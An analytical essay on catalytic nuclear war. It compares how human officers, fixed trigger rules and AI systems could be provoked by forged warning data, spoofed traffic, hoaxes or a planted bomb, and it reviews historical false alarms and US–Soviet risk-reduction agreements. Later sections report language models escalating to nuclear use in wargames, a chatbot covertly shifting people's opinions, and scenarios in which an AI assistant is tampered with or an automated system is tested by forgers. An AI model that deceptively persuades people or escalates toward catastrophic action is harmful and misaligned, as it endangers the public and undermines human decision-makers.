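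Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) confirms that Météo-France, the national weather service, examined the data, inspected the station and complained to the airport police about tampering. These reports do not establish who did it or how. If somebody heated the sensor, authenticating its data would not have exposed the fraud. The meteorologists could, however, compare the spikes with readings from years of ordinary evenings and then inspect the instrument.

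### Forged network traffic

An intrusion-prevention system monitors a computer network and blocks traffic that looks like an attack. By 2007 nearly every organisation relied on systems that detect or prevent intrusions, according to the American standards institute NIST (2007). Some of these systems also block the address that the suspicious traffic appears to come from, which makes them easy to turn against innocent people. The sender of a packet, the small unit in which data crosses a network, can alter its return address, as the security writer Farrow explains.

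The trade magazine Network Computing gives the example of an attacker who sends several thousand packets that seem to come from every address owned by AOL, which was then a large internet provider. The system blocks the address on each packet, so the network's owner ends up cutting off AOL's customers without the attacker having to break into anything.

Many kinds of connection have a good defence against this trick. The receiving computer first replies to the claimed address and waits for a correct response, which a forger usually can't give because the reply goes to someone else. Network Computing's *NIP Attacks in the Bud* therefore advises never blocking an address because of traffic that skips this exchange, and not blocking any address for too long. Indian officials used the same kind of check in 2008 when they told a hoax caller that the minister would ring back.

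In October 2024, someone attacked Tor, a network of volunteer-run servers, called relays, that hides its users' identities. The attacker probed computers around the internet with packets forged to look as if they came from the relays. SecurityWeek's *IP Spoofing Attack Tried to Disrupt Tor Network* reports that the probes triggered automated complaints to the relays' internet providers, and that some relays went offline as a result. In *Defending the Tor network*, Gus (2024), the Tor Project's community lead, wrote that volunteers and outside researchers had found the source and got it shut down on 7 November, eighteen days after the complaints began. In a message to relay operators, Gus said that only a few relays had gone offline, and only temporarily.

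The damage was trivial, but the attack had the same structure as a catalytic war. The attacker made strangers believe that an innocent party was attacking them, and their automatic response caused almost all the harm. The complaints went out at once, but finding the real source took more than two weeks.

### MonsterMind

Automatically counterattacking an innocent address is more serious than blocking it, because the counterattack could be an act of war. In an interview published by Wired in August 2014, Edward Snowden, the former contractor who had leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), described a programme called MonsterMind. Zetter (2014), also writing in Wired, reported that the agency was still developing it and that few details were available.

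MonsterMind would look for traffic patterns that indicated a known or suspected foreign attack, and would block the attack before it entered the country. Programs had done this for decades, according to the passage that the security expert Schneier (2014) quotes in *New Snowden Interview in Wired*. Unlike them, MonsterMind would also "automatically fire back, with no human involvement", according to the extract in Statewatch's *James Bamford interviews Edward Snowden*.

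Snowden objected that attackers often route attacks through computers in innocent third countries. He told Wired, in remarks quoted by NDTV, that someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and that the United States might end up "shooting back at a Russian hospital". The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* reports his fear that this could start a war by accident. The title of a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, *Monstermind or the Doomsday Machine*, compares MonsterMind to Kahn's doomsday machine.

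The reply check that exposes a forged return address would not solve this problem. If an attacker has taken over a hospital's computer, the attack comes from that computer, which would pass the check. MonsterMind could identify the computer correctly and still strike the hospital instead of the attacker.

Snowden's account is the only public evidence for the strike-back feature, and nothing shows that the agency ever switched it on, let alone that anyone provoked it. His objection doesn't depend on whether it was used, because hackers do think about whom others will blame. In the same interview, he said that NSA hackers had accidentally caused an internet outage in Syria. According to the passage Schneier quotes, someone joked that if Syria caught them, "we can always point the finger at Israel".

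### What carries over to nuclear systems

The programs in these cases mostly worked as designed, but they responded to signals that usually, but not always, meant what the designers assumed, such as a headline from a trusted account or the return address on a packet. A rule that treats an explosion in Moscow as proof of an American attack has the same weakness.

The damage in these cases ended in ways that would not apply to a nuclear launch. Exchanges cancelled trades, and relays came back online. Markets also tend to correct themselves, because a trader who thinks shares have fallen too far can make money by buying them. Nobody has a similar incentive to offset a mistaken nuclear launch, and the country under attack would probably launch its own weapons. A government can recall bombers but not ballistic missiles. The 2013 correction came within about six minutes, soon enough for the stock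 market but too late for a missile that had already left its silo.

A nuclear forger would also have far fewer chances to learn than Sarao, who tried to manipulate prices tens of thousands of times over five years, at almost no cost per attempt, and could see at once how the market reacted. If a trick works once in every 1,000 attempts, someone who can try it 5,000 times is almost certain to succeed at least once. A group with one stolen bomb has only a 0.1 per cent chance, far below the 6 per cent needed in the earlier payoff example, so a trick that could make a spoofer rich would be useless to the group. This kind of manipulation persists in markets because traders can repeat it at little cost. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research finding that AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who follow price trends.

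But rarity also hurts the owner of a nuclear system. Trading firms and network engineers have seen many false inputs and changed their rules in response. Within five days of the flash crash, the heads of six American exchanges had agreed on a framework for stronger trading halts. The owner of a nuclear system has no comparable record of attempted deceptions to learn from, and might discover a flaw in its rule only when somebody exploits it.

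These cases can't be used to estimate how often an attempt to provoke an automated system would lead to war. They became public because the response was visible, and nobody has counted the forged headlines and packets that programs correctly ignored. They also don't cleanly compare machines with people, since journalists and human traders believed the 2025 tariff headline too.

The trading halt is an appealing safeguard to copy because it works without anyone knowing what caused the fall, but it depends on one exchange handling every trade, as the futures exchange did for the E-mini. Shares traded on many exchanges, and when the New York Stock Exchange slowed its trading on 6 May, orders moved to others that were still running automatically. Schapiro reported that some people thought this had made the shortage of buyers worse. Two hostile nuclear states have no common body that could pause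 both sides, so if both had automated retaliation systems and one paused its own, the other's would keep running.

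## What human decision-makers can do that a fixed rule cannot

Since no outside body can halt both sides, any pause has to come from within each state's command system. During four well-known false alarms, the pause came from officers who saw signs of an attack and decided not to believe them. The United States had two of these alarms, in November 1979 and June 1980, the Soviet Union had one in September 1983, and Russia had one in January 1995. The officers asked whether the pattern looked like a real attack, checked it against independent sources, and waited. They could also have asked the other side, but no published account describes anyone doing so.

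All four alarms were accidents, so they are much better evidence of how people handle error than of how people would handle a skilled deceiver who had studied what they look for.

### Doubting the pattern

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding the bunker that monitored the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. Relations with the West were bad. The United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001, *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*). A siren sounded and a red screen showed the word "launch". A minute later the computer reported a second missile, and then three more. It rated the warning's reliability as "highest". Petrov telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction.

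Petrov later gave two reasons for doubting the alert. One was that nobody starts a war with only five missiles, a remark Forden quotes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The other was that the alert was so strong and clear that it made him suspicious. A target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he was not sure that this was possible in the circumstances, he told the BBC thirty years after the event (*Stanislav Petrov*, 2013).

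An engineer could program Petrov's doubt that a real attack would involve so few missiles. A rule that ignored any attack of fewer than fifty missiles would have ignored the five reported to him, which were really sunlight reflected from high clouds. But the rule would not have helped if the reflections had looked like hundreds of launches, in which case Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have fired its missiles by mistake. Petrov's doubt about the clarity of the signal is harder to program, because a rule normally treats a stronger reading as stronger evidence, while he treated it as a reason for suspicion.

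The computer passed such alarms up the chain of command automatically, and at least three levels above Petrov could have rejected this one, although many retellings credit him alone with preventing a nuclear war. If Podvig is right that Soviet leaders would have waited for explosions before launching, a launch was unlikely even if no one had rejected the alarm. Petrov's judgement was still good, but he was never certain, and he told the BBC that the odds had been 50-50.

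The alarms of June 1980 looked wrong for simpler reasons. NORAD constantly tested its lines to other command posts by sending messages that normally had zeros in the spaces for the number of attacking missiles. On 3 June, a faulty chip that cost less than fifty cents began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. At about 2:25 a.m., a display at the Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. The Pentagon's display showed nothing for twelve minutes, then 200 missiles, then 220 that had supposedly already landed.

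Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the false alerts for the Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), says every command post judged the data false within minutes because the numbers followed no logical sequence, the displays at different posts showed different attacks, and the sensors had detected nothing.

In November 1979 the pattern helped much less, because the training scenario on NORAD's screens looked like a real mass attack and the staff could not tell at once that it was false. A competent forger would try to produce a similar display and avoid the random 2s.

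### Finding an independent source

Other evidence showed that the 1979 scenario was not a real attack. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the episode to President Carter in a memorandum filed with Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The satellites and radars sent their most important data directly to several command posts as well as to NORAD's computers. Within sixty seconds, officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed discrepancies. The NORAD display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, while radars that were working normally showed none. The officers ruled out an attack in less than six minutes (Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight). By then, fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard.

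Nobody ever worked out exactly what had gone wrong. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander wrote that his staff could not reproduce the failure and that human error, computer error or both might have caused it (Hartinger, 1980). The officers had correctly rejected the alarm without knowing what had caused it.

A hypothetical example shows why it is strong evidence against an attack when a good sensor detects nothing. Suppose a realistic display has made a commander 90 per cent sure that a mass attack is under way, or odds of 9 to 1. Suppose also that the satellites would miss such an attack only one time in 100 and never report one that isn't there. If they detect nothing, the odds fall to 0.09 to 1, or about 8 per cent. If the radars are equally good, fail independently and also detect nothing, the probability drops below 0.1 per cent.

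The satellites' silence is weaker evidence against an attack if an enemy might have caused it. If the commander thinks an attacker would manage to blind the satellites half the time, their silence lowers the odds of an attack only to 4.5 to 1, and he remains 82 per cent sure that one is under way.

In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights. Its flight looked to Russian radar crews like that of a Trident, an American submarine missile, sent to explode high in the atmosphere and blind the radars before a larger attack. The crews tracked the rocket and saw that it was heading away from Russia. Forden adds that Russia's satellites still covered the American missile fields around the clock, so President Yeltsin's advisers could see that no larger attack had begun.

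Analysts disagree about how serious this alarm was. Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), which collects Western and Russian accounts, quotes one former CIA official who called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Podvig, in the same collection, doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin and rates the danger at 3 out of 10. He finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene a day later. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress that the Russians had shown "a greater degree of strategic inquisitiveness", according to the Nuclear Museum. PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* (2005) notes that Russia has never officially disclosed the details.

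A fixed rule can require several sensors to agree, but a person can also consult a source that the rule's designers did not list. In 2008, for example, American officials could check a hoax by reaching the real Indian minister. This makes deception harder, because a forger who has prepared for every check in the rule cannot easily prepare for a telephone call that nobody planned to make.

### Asking the other side, and waiting

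Moscow and Washington discussed the 1979 false alarm only after it was over. Five days later, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger". The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that the American reply called parts of his message "inaccurate and unacceptable", which a senior State Department adviser thought gratuitously insulting. Before the 1995 rocket launch, Norway had notified more than thirty countries, including Russia, but the notice never reached the radar crews.

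Asking the suspected attacker for an explanation would be more useful in a catalytic crisis than in an accident. A government that a third party has framed knows that it is innocent, and may be able to show where its submarines are or name a suspect. But its denial alone proves little, since a guilty government would deny the attack too. Forden makes a similar argument about a joint warning centre that Washington offered Moscow after 1995. He writes that Russia would never believe that the United States would pass on warning of its own attack. Hotlines let governments ask within minutes, but they don't make the answer more credible.

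Decision-makers can wait to see whether missiles arrive, which does not require them to trust anyone. After 23 minutes without an explosion, Petrov knew he had been right to report a false alarm. Waiting also resolved a warning about real missiles in March 1980, when the Soviet Union launched four from a submarine near the Kuril Islands as part of an exercise. The possible landing area for one of them seemed to include part of North America. Senior American officers held an emergency conference and ended it five minutes later, once they knew the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

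A third party that can forge warning data but has no weapons has almost no chance of provoking retaliation from decision-makers who will wait half an hour, because the reported attack will never arrive. Waiting helps less if the third party detonates a real bomb, because half an hour is not enough time to find out who planted it.

### Officers who follow a rule by hand

People do not always use their discretion. Before June 1980, the duty officer at the Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert the bomber force on any indication of a missile attack. This was a trigger rule, although it triggered only preparation. On 3 June, within two minutes of the first false missile count, he sent the crews to their aircraft and had them start the engines. A minute later, NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything.

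Three days later, NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find the fault when the same kind of false numbers appeared. The duty officer sent the crews out again. The officers' conference on the alarm ended after four minutes, but the Strategic Air Command took another 13 minutes to stand its crews down.

*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs both alarms minute by minute and concludes that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". Operators who could see that the satellites and radars were detecting nothing still gave great weight to a screen of random numbers. Podvig suggests that it might have helped if their checklists had included the option of not trusting the machine. On 3 June, nine minutes after NORAD had assessed the information as false, the Pentagon's duty officer escalated to a higher-level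 conference. Hart and Goldwater say he did this to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a conference at that level triggered its own preparations, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off.

Hart and Goldwater were more forgiving, calling the order to the bomber crews prudent because bombers have only a few minutes to escape and the crews could switch the engines off again. Their figures also suggest the officers were good at sorting signals. In the eighteen months to June 1980, American officers held 147 conferences on detections that might have threatened North America. They held only four at the next level, and none at the highest, which brings in the president.

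The Air Force then changed the rule so that, under most conditions, the duty officer had to compare NORAD's figures with data directly from the sensors before he alerted anyone. A forger who could corrupt only the NORAD display would have caused bomber crews to start their engines in June 1980, but probably could not have done so a year later.

Scepticism also carries risks. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that repeated false alarms must not lead anyone to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack if an enemy had first fed stray data into the system. Podvig worries that officers trained to expect such tricks may find it harder to dismiss an ordinary false alarm.

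### The few minutes a president may have

Whether these methods help depends on how long they take. A Russian land-based missile takes a little under thirty minutes to reach the United States. Assessing the warning, briefing the president and carrying out the launch all use part of that time. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, cite an estimate that the president would have at most twelve minutes to decide.

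Officials who lived through alarms recalled having even less time. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, thought the president would have three to seven minutes. Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, received a false report of a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. He said afterwards that he had wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*.

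| False alarm | What settled it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Satellites and radars showed no missiles | Six to eight minutes |
| 3 June 1980 | Sensors showed nothing and the displays disagreed | Three minutes to NORAD's first all-clear, 32 to the end of the conference |
| September 1983 | Petrov's doubts, then the absence of explosions | A few minutes to reject, 23 to be sure |
| January 1995 | The track led away from Russia | A few minutes in most accounts, half an hour in one |

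Leaders can quickly compare sensors within twelve minutes, and some of these comparisons could have been done in seven. Under launch on warning, they can therefore still question the pattern and look for a second source, but they do not have time to wait for an explosion, the evidence that is hardest to forge.

Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning with a report of 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski said he would wait for confirmation before calling Carter, but he was already convinced that the United States had to hit back. A second call raised the number to 2,200. He was a minute from telephoning the president when Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, and Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour fits June better, since Forden says the November alarm started shortly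 before nine in the morning. On either date, Brzezinski was right to wait for confirmation, but he had accepted a false attack as real.

### Experiments on pressure, trust and persuasion

No experiment can put a real president through a real attack, but Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg's peace research institute have come closer than most by using virtual reality. Volunteers wearing headsets play the president. Officers tell them that about 300 Russian missiles are on the way, and they have roughly fifteen minutes to choose among retaliation plans, each with an estimated death toll, or to do nothing. In early trials, a large majority ordered a nuclear strike.

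The volunteers were not presidents, knew that nobody would die, and had no satellite feed of their own to check. But they faced the situation a third party would try to create, with a credible warning, a short deadline and a menu of attacks, and most of them responded as the third party would want.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) tested automation bias on a larger scale, surveying 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then saw advice from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Many political leaders probably belong in the middle group. However, the participants were ordinary citizens,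 and identifying an aircraft in a survey is much less stressful than assessing a missile attack.

In a 2026 experiment, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In another that year, with 3,160 participants, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla had a chatbot covertly argue against people's views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21 points.

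A third party might tamper with an AI assistant that a leader's staff use every day, so that it gradually makes a rival look more threatening. The second experiment suggests that this would achieve little. Open argument is far more persuasive, but it has to reach the leader at the right moment, and his advisers can argue back. Neither study involved nuclear weapons, and people may hold their views on an economic policy more or less firmly than their views on whether an attack has begun.

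### An AI system that checks before it acts

Petrov's reasoning doesn't have to be done by a person. An AI model could compare an alarm with every recorded exercise, query all the satellites and radars within seconds, and detect that the supposed attacker's leaders are giving speeches in their own capital. It might have ended the alarm of 3 June 1980 in the first minute. In Barrett's scenario of two terrorist bombs, it could take account of the explosion near Washington, which Perimeter's reported rule could not consider. So automation doesn't have to mean a fixed rule, and comparing only fixed rules with people leaves out AI models, which may soon be the more likely design.

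The published wargames give reason to worry about how such a system would behave. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model chose to surrender. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when the game had a known end point. Models may therefore share the human weakness under time pressure that launch on warning exposes.

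Behaviour also varies between models. Jensen and colleagues (2025), at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, put about 400 foreign policy scenarios to seven models. Some recommended escalation much more readily than others, and some gave different advice depending on which country they were advising. A state's choice of model would therefore affect how readily its system favoured escalation, and the state might not know about that tendency when it installed the model.

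These studies are limited because newer models have replaced the ones they tested, and neither study had a third party forging evidence. A model playing a fictional leader may also treat the crisis as a game to be won. Other writers rely on invented cases. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Johnson (2025) retells his story of a "flash war" over Taiwan as a warning, but he has no data on how likely such a war is.

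An adaptive system that reads news and intelligence reports can be misled by a hoax call or a fabricated video, neither of which would affect a rule that counts explosions. Its defences may also fail once attackers adapt to them, as most of the twelve defences tested for language models did.

A forger also has no copy of the president on which to test his forgeries, but he could test thousands on a stolen copy of an automated system, or on a similar system, and then use only one that worked. He would still have to reproduce that forgery in the real system's sensors.

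Finally, the designers have to decide what the system does if it asks for confirmation and none comes. If it launches when time runs out, the forger can concentrate on blocking the confirmation, but if it holds fire, a real attacker can block the confirmation to prevent retaliation. Human decision-makers face this choice too, but they can make it during the crisis instead of years in advance.

Even an AI system that only advises could make a warning harder to check. In 1980 the bomber command could telephone NORAD and learn that the sensors showed no attack. Podvig asks what such a call would achieve if the screen showed an AI system's assessment and NORAD did not know how the system had produced it either.

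### Four arrangements compared

Whether people are easier to provoke than machines depends on how much time people have to decide, what the machine responds to and what the third party can do. The entries below are judgements based on the evidence so far, because nobody has tested the four arrangements against the same deception.

| What the third party does | People under launch on warning | People who can wait | Fixed rule | Adaptive AI system |
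|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads a hoax or fake video | Could raise the alarm in a crisis, unlikely to cause a launch alone | Very unlikely to succeed | No direct effect | Could succeed if the system reads such material |
| Feeds matching false data into several sensors | Could well succeed in a crisis | Very unlikely to succeed, since no explosions follow | Succeeds if the rule acts on warnings | Depends on whether the system may wait |
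| Explodes one bomb and hides its origin | Could succeed if leaders expect more to follow | Less likely, but suspicion may last | Succeeds if one explosion meets the conditions | Depends on how readily the system blames the usual suspect |

Human decision-makers who can wait are the hardest to provoke with false warning data, and probably with a single bomb. A fixed rule is better at resisting hoaxes because it does not take them as input. The easiest target is a fixed rule with loose conditions that a third party can meet. The third party can trigger it even when there is no crisis, and the rule does not check whether an enemy would have reason to send only one bomb.

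If a rule is strict, requiring both many explosions and missile tracks from the enemy's territory, a third party would probably find it easier to provoke a frightened president with twelve minutes to decide. Hurried people also differ less from a rule than they seem to, as the bomber command showed twice in one week. But with people there is still a chance that somebody like Petrov is on duty. He believed that his colleagues, all professional soldiers, would have raised the alarm.

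The adaptive system is the hardest to rank by how easily it can be provoked. If it had hours to work and were allowed to do nothing, it might be nearly as hard to provoke as patient people, and quicker to notice a forgery. If it had a short deadline, or the attacker had a copy of it, it could be easier to provoke than a strict rule.

How much time people have to decide depends partly on which weapons survive an attack, but Brown and Lewis argue that it also depends on what the military has been ordered to prepare for. Some reformers want to make missiles slower to launch, for instance by storing the warheads separately. Brown and Lewis take seriously the objection that in a crisis both sides would race to put the warheads back, and the side that finished first might be tempted to strike. They propose instead that the president tell the military to plan and train on the assumption that retaliation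 will come days after an attack. Some weapons would stay on alert so that the president could still respond quickly, but officers would also have plans for identifying the attacker before launching.

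## Agreements to consult before retaliating

A state that plans to retaliate days after an attack could use some of that time to talk to the main suspect. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately about unexplained nuclear incidents and interference with their warning systems. Russia inherited the Soviet obligations. The agreement came out of talks in which the Soviets had proposed more cooperation against third parties than the United States wanted.

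### The note at the concert

In April 1970 American and Soviet negotiators met in Vienna for a round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which mainly concerned missiles and missile defences. Vladimir Semenov, who led the Soviet delegation, also wanted an agreement on accidental and unauthorised launches, and on preventing a war that began with a "provocative attack by a third party". Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, reported this in a telegram quoted in the editors' notes to *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation* (Smith, 1970). Semenov's only concrete example was a limit on where missile submarines could patrol.

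That limit could have helped with Kahn's problem of a missile fired from an unidentified submarine. If both superpowers kept their submarines out of a stretch of ocean, a missile fired from there would more likely belong to a third party. The limit could also have moved American submarines farther from Soviet targets, so Washington had reason to suspect a second motive.

By early July, Semenov had handed Smith a note on the subject at a concert. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, discussed it with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, on 9 July. In the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger says the note seemed almost to suggest "a form of alliance" against countries that had engaged in provocative acts. He saw no great technical difficulty in arranging how the two governments would notify each other. The political side worried him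 more, because the cooperation the Soviets had in mind would significantly change the postwar international order. Nixon had concluded that the matter was too political for SALT and that the two governments should handle it at a higher level. When Kissinger suggested a way to do that, Dobrynin evaded the offer and said he was ready to discuss the Middle East.

Neither man named China in that part of the conversation, but American officials had it in mind. In December 1969, Kissinger sent Nixon a paper suggesting that Moscow might see SALT as "a kind of reinsurance" against an American reaction if it took punitive measures against China. The same month, Nixon ordered that nobody tell Dobrynin about renewed American talks with the Chinese. Both documents are in the U.S. Department of State's *Expansion of the Kissinger–Dobrynin Channel and Further Discussions on the Middle East*. In June 1970,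 Kissinger reported that the Soviets would accept missile defences limited to stopping attacks by third countries. Nixon wrote "very significant! China" beside the remark, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*.

The Soviet Union was therefore asking the United States for something close to a pact against provocateurs while Washington was quietly making overtures to China, the most likely target of such a pact. The pact would also have required someone to decide who the provocateur was, a practical objection that Kissinger did not raise with Dobrynin. A superpower that staged one of Kahn's "arranged accidents" to frame a small nuclear state could have called on the other superpower for support.

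The Soviet reasoning is less clear. Dobrynin told Kissinger that the delegation in Vienna had drafted the note, and that he had been afraid people would read too much into it. He said Moscow wanted an agreement on provocative attack but would not insist on any particular clause. Two days earlier he had told Kissinger that Semenov had orders to concentrate for a while on provocative and accidental attack. Yet the formal Soviet message they were discussing that day mentioned only the "accidental or unsanctioned use of nuclear weapons" and left out third parties. Moscow apparently cared about the subject but was willing to drop the wording that alarmed the Americans.

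### An argument about launching on warning

The same delegations disagreed that spring about whether a government would have time to consult anyone. Semenov said on 27 April that land-based missiles were less vulnerable than they seemed because, with early warning, the silos might be empty by the time an enemy struck them. Smith asked on 12 May whether he meant that a government should launch "solely on the possibly fallible reading of signals" from its warning systems. Smith said this seemed inconsistent with any real concern about accidental launch. *The Launch on Warning Question in the First Phase of SALT* (1973), a history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), describes the exchange.

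General Nikolai Ogarkov advised Semenov not to reply at once. Ogarkov later complained to an American general that a military man ought to know the answer, and claimed that the Soviets had taken the doctrine from American manuals. On 19 May Smith read out a statement by the US defence secretary, Melvin Laird, that launching on warning was "a very dangerous strategy", and said he would welcome a similar statement from the Soviets. Semenov thanked him for the clarification, and another Soviet delegate later said that Moscow considered the question closed.

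The Soviets had proposed a partnership against provocation but had not ruled out a policy that would leave no time to use it. Washington was also cautious, and before Smith spoke on 12 May it had his delegation revise the draft to remove any hint of joint systems for dealing with accidental launches.

### What the 1971 agreement requires

Two working groups negotiated the technical part that Kissinger had thought manageable, and the two governments signed it on 30 September 1971. The full text, in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), does not mention third parties, but three of its nine articles would still matter if a third party tried to start a war.

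Article 2 requires each government to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or "other unexplained incident" that may involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. A bomb of unknown origin in Chicago or Moscow would qualify because it would at first be unexplained. If the weapon belongs to one of the two countries, that country must also try to make it harmless. The article does not clearly cover missing plutonium, the kind of loss that Moscow denies in one of Ayson's routes to war.

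Under Article 3, each government must tell the other about unidentified objects that its missile warning systems detect and about "signs of interference with these systems or with related communications facilities". Again, the duty applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war between the two countries. This is close to a defence against Johnson's "double-sided" attack, in which two hacked states blame each other. If both obeyed Article 3, each would learn that the other had reported the same kind of intrusion, and both would have good reason to suspect a third party.

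Each government would find it hard to report interference with its warning system to a rival during a crisis. Doing so would reveal that somebody had got into the system, and perhaps that it no longer worked. The rival would also be the first suspect, and a government that believed the rival had blinded its satellites would be reluctant to confirm that the attack had succeeded.

Article 5 covers other unexplained nuclear incidents. Each side must act in a way that makes misunderstanding less likely and may ask the other for information, but the other does not have to answer. Under Article 6, both governments must send urgent messages mainly over the hotline, the direct link between Washington and Moscow that dates from 1963.

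None of these articles requires either country to delay retaliation until it has heard from the other. A second agreement, which Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1973, comes closer. It commits the two governments to consult urgently whenever either seems at risk of being drawn into a nuclear war, even if the danger arises from relations with or between other countries. But it does not limit the right of self-defence, so a government that believed it was under attack could still retaliate before consulting.

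The 1971 agreement was in force during the false alarms of 1979 to 1995, but apparently nobody used it during any of them, probably because officers had only a few minutes to decide whether an attack was real and spent them calling each other. In November 1979 and June 1980, an American official could also have argued that Article 3 did not apply, because the false missiles existed only on computer displays.

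### From the 1985 understanding to the Risk Reduction Centers

In June 1985 the United States and the Soviet Union partly filled the gap left in 1971 by agreeing on a common understanding of how the 1971 agreement applied to nuclear incidents involving terrorists or other unauthorised or unknown groups. This brought non-state third parties under the existing duty to notify and exchange information. It did not cover what the superpowers should do together about a hostile state, the problem that had worried Kissinger.

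By then the United States and the Soviet Union had more or less exchanged the positions they held in 1970. American politicians were now pressing the subject. In 1983 a working group led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had proposed centres that would watch around the clock for events that could lead to a nuclear incident, and keep the two countries in close contact if terrorists got hold of a nuclear weapon. A Senate resolution the next year listed a terrorist group with nuclear arms among the ways a confrontation might begin. Moscow was now preoccupied with a direct American attack, according to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023).

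The centres they created in 1987 did much less than Nunn and Warner had wanted. CIA reports from the time show that the American delegation had proposed various roles for the centres, including notice of military exercises, and that the Soviet delegation insisted on a narrower one, though some American commentators blamed the Reagan administration. The agreement, which Friedersdorf (1988) sent to the Conference on Disarmament in *Letter Dated 8 March 1988*, required the centres to carry only notices of ballistic missile launches. Either side could send other messages "at its own discretion as a display of good will". A warning about a third party would be one of these optional messages, unless the sender used the hotline.

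The equipment at the centres would have stopped a hoaxer like the one who telephoned Pakistan's president in 2008. Each centre had a fax terminal of the same make and model. A security device combined every message with random key data from a floppy disk, and each country delivered the key data to the other through its embassy. A caller without the right disk could not have produced a readable message. Operators still test the line every two hours, according to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, so they should notice a failure long before the line is needed in a crisis.

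The best example of its use comes from 11 September 2001. The United States put its forces on high alert after the attacks, and officials wanted Moscow to know why. The Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, sent a message through the centre that explained the alert and added, "This is not directed at Russia". The message addressed the danger that Ayson saw in an American alert after a terrorist attack. It probably helped that Vladimir Putin was not expecting a war. He was the first foreign leader to telephone President Bush with an offer of help.

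Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with the Norwegian rocket launch of 1995, when Russia's foreign ministry never passed Norway's notice to the defence ministry. The Russian risk reduction centre is in the defence ministry, so a notice sent through the centre would presumably have reached the right people. Gottemoeller, a former American arms control negotiator, clearly thinks well of the centres, but she and Zhukov concede there is little public evidence that the centres have prevented an escalation.

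### What still works, and between whom

Most messages sent through the centres are routine. In 2022 the American centre handled about 5,000 notifications, and two in five concerned New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Only twelve fell under "service and miscellaneous", the category where a message like Armitage's would presumably go. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the United States kept sending notices on its own until June. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, which removed much of the centres' daily work.

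The 1971 and 1987 agreements have no end date and don't depend on New START. A 1988 agreement on notice of ballistic missile launches also outlasted the treaty's suspension, and both countries said they would keep using the centres to send these notices. In November 2024, during the war in Ukraine, Russia fired a new type of missile, the Oreshnik, at the city of Dnipro. The Kremlin said its centre had sent Washington a notice thirty minutes before the launch, and the Pentagon confirmed that it had received a short warning. American officers had good reason to want advance notice, because the Oreshnik can carry nuclear warheads.

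Other pairs of nuclear states have much less. Published agreements give the following picture of the pairs that matter most.

| Pair | Notice of unexplained nuclear incidents | Advance notice of missile launches |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Russia | Yes, since 1971 | Yes |
| Russia and China | None | Yes |
| India and Pakistan | Only accidents with their own nuclear weapons | Ballistic missile tests |
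| United States and China | None | No standing agreement |
| China and India | None | None |
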